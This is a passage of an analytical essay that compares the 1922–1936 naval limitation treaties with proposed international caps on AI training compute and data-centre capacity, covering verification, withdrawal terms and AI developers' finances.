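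The public learned the details in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for $257,655 in back pay. Time's *National Affairs* reports that he described spending sums "well up in six figures" to break up the conference. Hoover (1929), in *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction*, demanded an explanation from the companies and objected to firms with a financial interest in warships secretly trying to defeat a limit on them. Bethlehem's president, E. G. Grace, replied that a manager had hired Shearer only as an observer, that the company's leaders had not known, and that they had ended the arrangement once they found out.

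Senator Borah, whose resolution had helped bring about the Washington conference, persuaded the Senate to investigate. Clinton Bardo of New York Shipbuilding, the yard that had launched the condemned battleship *Washington*, testified that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all and had never authorised him to enter the cruiser dispute. He also said, as reported in Papers Past, that American shipbuilders had spent $143,000 lobbying for the Merchant Marine Act of 1928, which supported civilian shipping. Shipbuilders therefore spent about three times as much seeking other work as the three companies paid Shearer, who opposed the naval limit.

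Witnesses disagreed about Shearer's influence. Drew Pearson, a reporter who had covered the conference, called him a real influence against British and American goodwill, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929). William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the British navy in 1927, complained that propaganda had deliberately misrepresented him as opposing America's claim to an equal fleet, which he had accepted. But when Shearer testified, he backed down, denying that he had broken up the conference and insisting that no American delegate wanted it to fail, according to Papers Past's *Naval Propagandist*.

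Shearer's lawsuit gave him a reason to exaggerate his role, and the dispute over cruiser sizes was serious enough that it could have wrecked the talks without him. He may have had more effect at home. In 1929 Congress passed a bill for fifteen cruisers, and Shearer claimed in a letter to the president of Newport News that a secret British document he had obtained helped pass it. The companies' motive is clearer than their effect. The 1922 treaty had stopped work on battleships in private American yards, and the companies paid someone to watch, and perhaps disrupt, the next talks.

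### London, 1930

After the stock market crash of October 1929, governments again wanted to cut spending, and navies were easy to cut. In London in April 1930, the three largest naval powers agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. All five of the original powers put off building replacement battleships until the end of 1936, under the first article of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps), which extended the ten-year holiday to fifteen years.

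The United States had planned 23 heavy cruisers and accepted 18. Britain dropped three from its programme, and Japan stopped at the twelve it had, according to the First Lord of the Admiralty in Papers Past. The American and British cuts together came to eight ships, or up to 80,000 tons. They partly reversed the 1920s substitution of cruisers for capital ships, eight years after the Washington treaty.

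Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent of American strength in these smaller classes. It got 69.75 per cent overall but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. To soften this, the Americans agreed to finish their last heavy cruisers slowly, so Japan would have 72.2 per cent of American strength in that class in 1935 and less each year after that. This made agreement easier in 1930, but it also meant Japan's position would start to worsen just as the treaties came up for renewal.

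Admiral Katō Kanji, the head of the naval staff (no relation of the Katō who had signed in 1922), fought the treaty in Tokyo. On the day Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio in Washington, he had shouted, in tears, that his war with America began that day. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to overrule him. Six weeks after Hamaguchi won final approval for the treaty, a gunman shot him, and he died months later. Katō's allies gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of senior posts.

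### Japan gives notice

The treaty was to stay in force until at least 31 December 1936. Any one of the five powers could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. The notice came less than thirteen years after the signing, although Finke places it "at the end of the 24-year period".

Japan's ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to abolish the ratios. It had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice to end the treaty, and acted alone when they refused. Hull (1934) answered in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that countries with different coastlines and commitments should have equal security, not equal fleets. Neither government could compromise much, because Japanese officers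 had treated the 60 per cent ratio as an insult for twelve years, and the Americans and British thought that an equal Japanese fleet would dominate the western Pacific.

The financial reason for restraint had also weakened. In the 1920s most political leaders believed that cutting arms spending would help their economies. By the mid-1930s many believed the opposite, because government spending seemed to revive growth, so the savings from a naval limit no longer looked like a benefit to them. Roosevelt paid for new warships from a programme meant to create jobs.

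The powers met again in London from December 1935 to March 1936. Japan walked out on 15 January. The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that still limited the size and guns of individual ships but no longer limited a fleet's total tonnage. It also raised the age at which a battleship was due for replacement from 20 to 26 years (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). An escape clause let the signatories exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did, which Japan was plainly about to do.

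### Was there an overhang?

In the LessWrong discussion, the reader who suggested the treaty as a case of overhang pointed to ten battleships and 141 aircraft carriers built after it ended. The figures match American production for the Second World War, but they are weak evidence that the country was catching up on construction the treaty had held back.

Ten battleships is a small number compared with the sixteen capital ships in the 1916 programme alone. The ten entered service between 1941 and 1944. Of the 141 carriers, only about 27 were fleet carriers. The rest were escort carriers, small, slow ships that the Americans built quickly, some of them for Britain, to protect convoys and support landings. The Americans needed them because of German submarines and the Pacific campaign, and would have needed them whatever the navies had agreed in 1922.

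The timing also suggests that the treaty was not holding back a mass of ready capability, because building did not surge when the limits ended in 1937. Under American plans made in 1936, the navy would not reach even its old treaty strength until 1942. Congress authorised a navy 20 per cent above treaty levels in 1938, but Roosevelt struggled to get the money. In July 1940, weeks after France fell and three and a half years after the treaty lapsed, Congress approved another 1,325,000 tons, two and a half times the treaty's ceiling for American capital ships.

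Aircraft quality and battleship size did build up during the limit. The treaty did not restrict the quality of aircraft, so a carrier of a given tonnage was far more dangerous in 1941 than in 1922. In 1937 Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato*, at nearly twice the old 35,000-ton maximum, and kept its size secret, but it took four years to build. British and American yards had lost skilled workers during years without orders, which slowed rearmament. On this evidence, the limit on ships caused at most a modest overhang, released over several years, and the war accounts for most of the rest of the buildup.

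### What historians make of it

Costlow makes the strongest case that the treaty failed, arguing that it pushed the competition into other ships and then weakened the democracies when they needed to rearm. Congress hesitated to pay for new ships that the next treaty might scrap. The British navy found it awkward to ask even for carriers it was allowed, because further cuts were expected. Japan kept building, and in September 1941 a Japanese government paper argued for attacking soon because American naval power would surpass Japan's "after next autumn". Costlow concludes that the limits helped create the opportunity for Japan's attack.

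That argument is hard to reconcile with his other claim, that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts governments had already decided on. If Congress would not have paid for the ships anyway, the treaty can hardly be blamed for their absence. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London in 1930 and ran the War Department in the Second World War, said much the same in his memoirs, where he blamed Congress, the president and public opinion. Krepon, who quotes him, also notes how slowly Washington reacted to Japan's notice. The United States never built up to its capital ship quota, so in most years the treaty was not what stopped it from building more. Costlow's point about expectations still holds, but it explains only part of the delay.

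The best case that the treaty succeeded, which Ellis draws from Jordan's book, judges it by its purpose. No power built more capital ships than its allotment, and none cheated with a design good enough to upset the balance. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, describes the aim as leaving each signatory enough force to defend itself while making it too risky to try for victory. By that standard the treaty worked for more than a decade. Ellis thinks it unfair to condemn an agreement about tonnage for failing to prevent a world war.

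Hall (1982) judges in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* that the treaty system did not stop naval rivalry but let Britain give up its supremacy to the United States with very little friction. He attributes the system's breakdown partly to the ship types and regions the treaties did not cover. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, most historians now accept that the treaties reduced defence spending and improved relations for a time, and that they depended on the political conditions of the 1920s.

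Maurer, whom Costlow quotes, mainly criticizes how the British and Americans responded when the system collapsed. He thinks they should have taken the collapse as a warning and rearmed quickly, instead of trying to keep the system going in a changed world. The exit clause had given them two years' notice, and they used little of that time.

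## A draft treaty that caps training compute instead of tonnage

The draft agreement Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 comes closer than any other proposal to a Washington treaty for AI. It has fifteen articles, a page of definitions and a long commentary. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body under it would organise inspections and adjust the agreement's numerical limits.

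The authors cite the naval treaty as a precedent for setting limits below what the parties already have and for exchanging inventories. The naval treaty named the ships to be scrapped, but the draft does not name any model or data centre to be shut down. In place of naval inventories, it would require a register of every large group of AI chips, giving their location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. The naval powers settled their lists before they signed, but under the draft countries would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to hand over the register, so each would sign without a full account of what the others held. The authors hope that intelligence agencies will have done much of the counting by then.

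### Thresholds, chips and researchers

Under the draft, anyone could train a model using less than 10²² FLOP without reporting it. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the total compute before starting. It could use only approved techniques and would need written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse. The technical body could test the model during training and halt the run if the results were worrying. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

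A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. According to the paper, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so no treaty could take them back. Under the limit, people could keep using these models but could not train them enough to make them much stronger.

To enforce these limits, the parties would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than sixteen H100s would have to sit in a declared, monitored site. The *Summary*, a short guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the authors work, compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. They would have to give two weeks' notice before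 moving any, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site. This looks feasible because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine that TSMC needs. The council could limit yearly production to prevent stockpiling.

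The draft also restricts research, whereas the 1922 treaty left naval architects free to design whatever they liked. It would ban work on making general-purpose training much more efficient, on spreading a training run across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. It concedes that a handful of people developing a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice. It calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that the cap would fail without it.

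### FLOP against tonnage

MIRI's draft treaty caps training compute, though MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do. Nobody can tell what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* therefore defends FLOP on practical grounds: a developer can calculate the figure before training, outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips, and it roughly tracks both cost and capability.

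Tonnage had similar advantages, and both measures need rules about what to count. The naval negotiators excluded fuel from a ship's tonnage. The draft treaty counts either the raw number of operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot reduce its total by switching to lower-precision arithmetic. MIRI accepts that some ambiguities remain.

Inspectors can measure a ship's weight long after it is built, and in 1936 a British dockyard discovered that an Italian cruiser was heavier than the treaty allowed. But a finished model contains no record of how many operations were used to train it. Inspectors who missed the training run would have to estimate the number from chip records, if any existed.

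The draft also has no counterpart to the naval treaty's ceiling on each navy's total tonnage. Its cap applies to a single training run, like the treaty's 35,000-ton limit on a single battleship. With the inspectors' approval, a developer could carry out as many runs below the cap as it wanted.

Limits of this kind also push effort elsewhere, as the naval treaty pushed navies towards cruisers and carriers. Under a cap on training compute, developers would probably let existing models compute for longer before answering. The paper cites this practice as an early sign that the draft treaty's reliance on training compute may not last.

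### Sixteen chips under a fixed cap

The length of a training run is the number of operations it requires, measured in FLOP, divided by the speed of the chips. At the low precision that developers now often use for training, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves half of this in practice, which the draft calls realistic but optimistic, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, 10²³ in 73 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, produced xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need a thousand years for that, even if the model fitted in their memory.

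The calculation also assumes that each group of sixteen works alone. If someone could link a hundred such groups without losing any speed, they would reach the banned level in 7.3 days. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for that today, and the ban on research into training across scattered sites is meant to prevent methods that would work over them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats such methods as a serious threat to any cap. Barnett, who wrote the draft with three others, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to watch for suspicious traffic.

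More efficient algorithms are harder to guard against. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor every year, for small and large runs alike, and the research ban does not slow this decline. If the factor is 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years reaches the capability that would have required 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. The table gives the results for several factors.

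| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after two years | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches Grok 4's | Years until a week on 16 H100s matches a 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The draft uses a factor of 3 for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. Weeks after the draft appeared, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reported much higher figures. It took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted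 by the author's judgement was 60. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought this too high but agreed that 3 was too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found that estimates for pre-training run to a factor of several a year, and warned against trusting the exact numbers.

The upper figures would be very damaging to the draft. MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. With a 60-fold improvement each year, a cap chosen in late 2025 would by mid-2027 allow models as capable as the largest known training run could produce when the cap was chosen.

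Algorithmic progress might slow under a cap, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain may come from the growth of compute itself. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, save more compute in larger training runs. Because developers were increasing compute about fourfold every year, one such invention would have looked like a steady stream of new ones. If so, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the gains would have been much smaller with constant compute. Nobody has observed progress under a fixed cap, so the rate under one could be well below the recent rate. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, however, the cap would need lowering within a few years unless the research ban worked.

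### What an inspector could see

Rivals could see a battleship even if they could not tell its exact weight, and the largest data centres are about as conspicuous. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Larger sites are easier to find in large part because they use more electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before any cooling. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use as much power as a large data centre and could conceal one.

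The timetable allows for the difficulty of monitoring small clusters by starting with the largest. Governments would bring clusters of more than 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest covered clusters would take two years, and MIRI admits that the sixteen-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable". MIRI also estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Anyone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

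Once inspectors had found the chips, they would still need to tell whether the chips were training models or running finished ones for customers. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips, so under the draft inspectors could fit cables too slow for training but fast enough to run a finished model. They could also install cameras, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. The draft cites an estimate that chips able to securely report their own use are probably two to five years away. Where no method gave enough confidence, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

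Software is the hardest part to check. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A government could sink a battleship in front of witnesses, but as Barnett points out, it might have no way to prove that it had deleted every copy of a model. Running a model takes only a few chips, while training one takes 10,000 or more. He concludes that a limit has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters.

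A model counts as dangerous here if it can speed up AI research enough to produce a more harmful successor. The draft assumes that existing models cannot do this, and describes that assumption as probably true in August 2025. Models have improved a great deal since. If the assumption no longer holds, inspectors would have to check what people use models for as well as what they train, which could be impossible, according to the draft.

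Inspections are also politically difficult. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt and spying a government would tolerate, and neither came from the science of detecting explosions. The talks failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

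The draft is more ambitious and allows up to twenty inspections of suspected sites in a country each year, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consensus of the executive council, and nothing in the draft bars the suspected country from voting, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Both countries would still have their spies, satellites and whistleblowers, and the draft offers whistleblowers asylum. That is more than the naval powers had, but it falls well short of a right to inspect the two countries that matter most.

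Daley considers a milder arrangement in which the two countries would declare their large training runs in advance without limiting them. It would need much of the same monitoring, but neither side would have to give up a model it wanted to build.

### A ceiling far below existing models

Critics can fairly object that the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars. By 2025, developers had trained some 30 models with more than ten times as much compute, and Grok 4 took 500 times as much. The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. The naval treaty required a much smaller reduction, with a 35,000-ton limit about 15 per cent below the average displacement of the capital ships the Americans had under construction. Capability grows far more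 slowly than compute, so developers would lose less than the factor of 500 suggests, but they would still give up the kind of model they now compete to build.

MIRI replies that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff an unknown distance away, and says the right response is to brake hard. People could keep using today's models, and by the time an agreement took effect, better algorithms would let a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a more capable model than it does now. The technical body could also revise the cap, though either country could veto the change.

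This is a good argument for caution, but not for any particular threshold. If nobody knows where the danger begins, the same reasoning would support 10²³ FLOP. The paper acknowledges that its thresholds are guesses, and calls adopting them a "gamble" that nobody could build superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods available when the agreement began.

They list other drawbacks. The agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and put secrets at risk through inspections. They say its tools for tracking chips and researchers could serve an authoritarian government, but they think an unrestrained race would concentrate power more. They also acknowledge that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign.

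In his later paper, Barnett groups the possible failures of such a regime by how easily governments could recover from them. A state that refuses inspectors can later admit them, but algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. The naval powers had more room for error because a government that regretted a limit on battleships could go back to building them.

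### Leaving the agreement

Finke is one of the few writers to ask how a limit on AI should end. He distinguishes relaxation conditions, which loosen the limit when met, for example by raising the compute cap a step, from termination conditions, which end the agreement for good. He surveyed treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate and found that none defines the success that would make it unnecessary. Their provisions for ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

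He grades seven options by four criteria: accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger), verifiability (whether the parties can agree that someone has met it), how much freedom it leaves each government, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
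| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions to a later body | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, which favours progress in safety and preparedness, but nobody has yet defined how much progress would be enough. He therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. He recognises that a fixed end date lets developers who expect the limit to lapse spend the time preparing to race.

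He would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up and starts to build a data centre. The shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members with a longer notice period might still be bound when the outsider was ready to train. In a study he cites, about 28 per cent of 86 international agreements had notice periods of four months or less.

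Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no one outside the treaty could catch up. He cites the relative success of the naval treaty, whose exit clause he reads as requiring members to stay for around 14 years and then give two years' notice. The powers did stay in while they had no legal way out. But Japan left at the first opportunity, so the clause shows only that a fixed term can hold until it expires.

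The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires twelve months' notice to withdraw. During that year the departing country would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters, and afterwards the others could still use sanctions or even force to stop it from building superintelligence. A country determined to leave might refuse to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. A country that kept its data centres could start a banned training run immediately, whereas Japan in 1934 still faced years of shipbuilding.

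The draft leaves out stronger safeguards that its authors mention. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Finke assumes that no such switch exists, in which case a great power would keep to the agreement mainly because breaking it would damage its reputation.

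## A cap on data centres and the claim that a pause would pay

Scher and colleagues would cap each training run but let developers keep building data centres. A 2026 post on the blog Continuations, *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, instead proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of data centres each could add. It suggests no limit on what the owners run in them. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

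The author expects the next stage of the race to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He thinks this depends on adding huge amounts of computing capacity, so even a crude limit on construction would delay it significantly. Other countries could join, and might be allowed to build more so that they could serve their own populations.

He looks to nuclear treaties for verification and does not mention the naval treaty. Governments would declare their largest data centres, as they declare nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspectorate would keep accounts of processors and memory, as the agency does for uranium and plutonium, and would visit sites, sometimes at short notice. He expects this to be easier than finding enrichment plants, because big data centres are conspicuous.

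The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China are recognised nuclear powers, so they accept only the inspections they volunteer for. A cap that bound them both would be more like the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which the two rivals inspected each other.

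The gigawatt is also an awkward unit for a cap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five data centre projects meant for one developer, Anthropic. They range from 168 to 430 megawatts and total 1.43 gigawatts. If governments had to declare only sites of a gigawatt or more, as the post suggests, they would not have to declare any of the five. The parties would need a much lower threshold, or would have to add up each owner's sites. And since newer chips do more work per watt, an owner could replace the chips in an old building and increase its compute without using more power.

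Still, a cap on capacity limits capital expenditure far more directly than a cap on training runs does. The author also makes a financial claim for it that the naval powers would have recognised. He says a slowdown would be "economically good for every AI player". He thinks businesses are years away from making full use of what current models can already do, so each further advance brings in less money while the capital expenditure required keeps compounding. If everyone slowed down together, revenue could catch up with spending.

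### Two companies and a market of 100

An invented example shows when that would be true. Two companies share a market worth 100 a year. If they both race or both pause, each takes 50. If only one races, it takes 90 and its rival takes 10. Racing costs 40 a year, while pausing costs 10, which covers running the existing models. The table gives one company's profit under these costs and two variations.

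| Costs | Both pause | Both race | Races alone | Pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing 40, pausing 10 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Racing 60, pausing 10 | 40 | −10 | 30 | 0 |
| Racing 40, pausing 35 | 15 | 10 | 50 | −25 |

With the first set of costs, both companies would much rather pause together and earn 40 each than race together and earn 10 each. But each races whatever the other does, because racing earns it 50 instead of 40 if its rival pauses, and 10 instead of nothing if its rival races.

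Racing earns a company 40 more in revenue than pausing, whether its rival pauses (90 instead of 50) or races (50 instead of 10), so racing is worthwhile as long as its extra cost is below 40. If both companies pause instead of racing, they still split the same 100, and each gains only the difference between the two costs. An agreement helps only when racing costs more than pausing, but less than 40 more.

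If racing costs 60, the extra cost is 50, and each company does best to pause even if its rival races, so they don't need a treaty. This is a small problem for the Continuations argument. Falling returns and rising costs do make a joint pause more attractive, but if they went far enough, developers would stop on their own. Developers have not stopped, so either costs have not reached that point or they expect a larger prize than the one in the example.

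Committed spending weakens the agreement most, because a company must make these payments whether or not it uses what it bought. Suppose this spending raises the cost of pausing to 35. The gain from pausing together then falls from 30 to 5. The reward for breaking the agreement rises from 10 to 35, because a company that races while its rival pauses still earns 50 and now gives up only 15. A company that pauses alone loses 25. The agreement is therefore worth less to each party and needs much stronger enforcement.

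The example also favours the pause by assuming that racing doesn't enlarge the market. With the first set of costs, both companies would prefer to race if racing made the market more than 60 per cent larger than it would be during a pause. With the committed costs, that threshold falls to 10 per cent.

Sales have lately grown much faster than that. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about twelve times the revenue of a year earlier, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had almost three times. Some of this growth must have come from better models, and some from customers slowly learning to use existing ones. The Continuations argument holds only if customers' learning contributed more. But Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described businesses pushing back against their AI bills, and quoted a complaint that some open-source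 models are as good "without the price tag". Customers like these may not spend more just because a pause gives them time.

Nobody seems to have measured how much economic growth depends on new frontier models rather than better use of existing ones. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) imagines that today's best models are free to all, and that people can still adapt them lightly, improve the software around them and reorganise companies to use them. He asks how much growth the world would lose over one year, or five, without new frontier models, and says he had not found a great analysis of this.

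### What the developers spend and owe

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of the year the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Its revenue was $16.3 billion and its operating loss was $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion, of which research compute made up about 57 per cent.

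If Anthropic could have dropped all of that compute and kept all its customers, its loss would have become a profit of about $9 billion. A real pause would save less, because some of the compute presumably went on safety research and on improving products already on sale, and Anthropic had contracted for much of its capacity in advance.

Anthropic's third-quarter results show the cost of competing for computing capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion, operating expenses of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Price cuts and discounts on new contracts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. The company mainly blamed $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than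 capacity booked years ahead (filing quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also cited $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

A pause would save money soonest on these short-term contracts. Without them, Anthropic would have made about $4.4 billion in the quarter, though it would also have lost some sales if customers were using part of that capacity.

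Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion under long-term contracts, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of 30 September 2026, $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The company expects to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed value.

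Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, comes to $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's payments. The payments then average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Revenue would have to grow by some 70 per cent to cover them, before Anthropic paid any salaries. Two more quarters of growth like the third would be enough, but in a pause that growth would have to come from existing models. Kahn puts the business that customers had contracted for but not yet received as of June at only about $10.8 billion, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

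Anthropic could survive a bad year because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice the first year's payments. It could therefore afford a short pause, but this doesn't show that a pause would be profitable.

About $213.8 billion of the commitments might also not have to be paid, because it is in agreements that a party may terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met, such as a supplier obtaining finance, premises or regulatory approval. Only $4.3 billion of this is due in the first year. According to an excerpt from PitchBook (2026), either side can end Anthropic's compute contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, though an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion.

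These conditions give a legal cap on construction an advantage over a promise not to train. If governments refused to approve new sites, some contracts for those sites would probably lapse, depending on their wording, and the developer would owe nothing for them. A company that only stopped training would still owe the minimum payments, including at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. In the example, a cap might bring the cost of pausing back down from 35 towards 10, while a training pause would leave it at 35.

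OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures come from press reports. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. These figures imply costs of about $21 billion, roughly twice its revenue. The true loss may be larger. Landymore puts the second-quarter loss at $10.1 billion, but The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* puts it at $12.3 billion, including pay in shares.

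*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the small market tracker AIStockWire, adds up signed compute contracts at face value, so the two companies' contracts can be roughly compared. Its total for Anthropic is lower than the filing's $895.4 billion, so the table is better for comparing the two than for exact sums.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
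| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Signed compute contracts | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Part marked non-cancellable | $441.7 billion | Mostly undisclosed |
| Contracts as years of current revenue | 10 | 18 |
| Company value in talks or plans | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

Anthropic can end even its non-cancellable agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. But a developer's decision to pause is not a breach by its supplier.

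OpenAI and Anthropic would enter a joint pause with quite different finances, unlike the two identical companies in the example. OpenAI loses far more money, so it would gain more from any costs it could actually cut, but it would need to halve its costs to break even on current revenue. Anthropic is already close to breaking even, and a pause might preserve its lead in sales.

Google is harder to compare with them, because its data centres serve its search engine and cloud customers as well as its own models. It also sells to its competitors. Anthropic owes it the $121.3 billion for cloud services, and Google has agreed to cover some of the rent on Anthropic's new data centres if the tenant fails to pay. A joint pause could save Google money on training its own models but cost it sales to Anthropic. Google can also afford to race for longer than a company that depends on investors' money,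 because it makes large profits from advertising.

### The months in which a model pays for itself

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes that a developer earns back "a significant fraction" of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison 2026). Each week of delay is expensive because it shortens that period. Ball was objecting to government limits on who could use new models, and he has since announced, on Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he is joining the company, so he has an interest in the matter. But Schneier and Sanders, who are critical of the developers, also call the payback period "very narrow" in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

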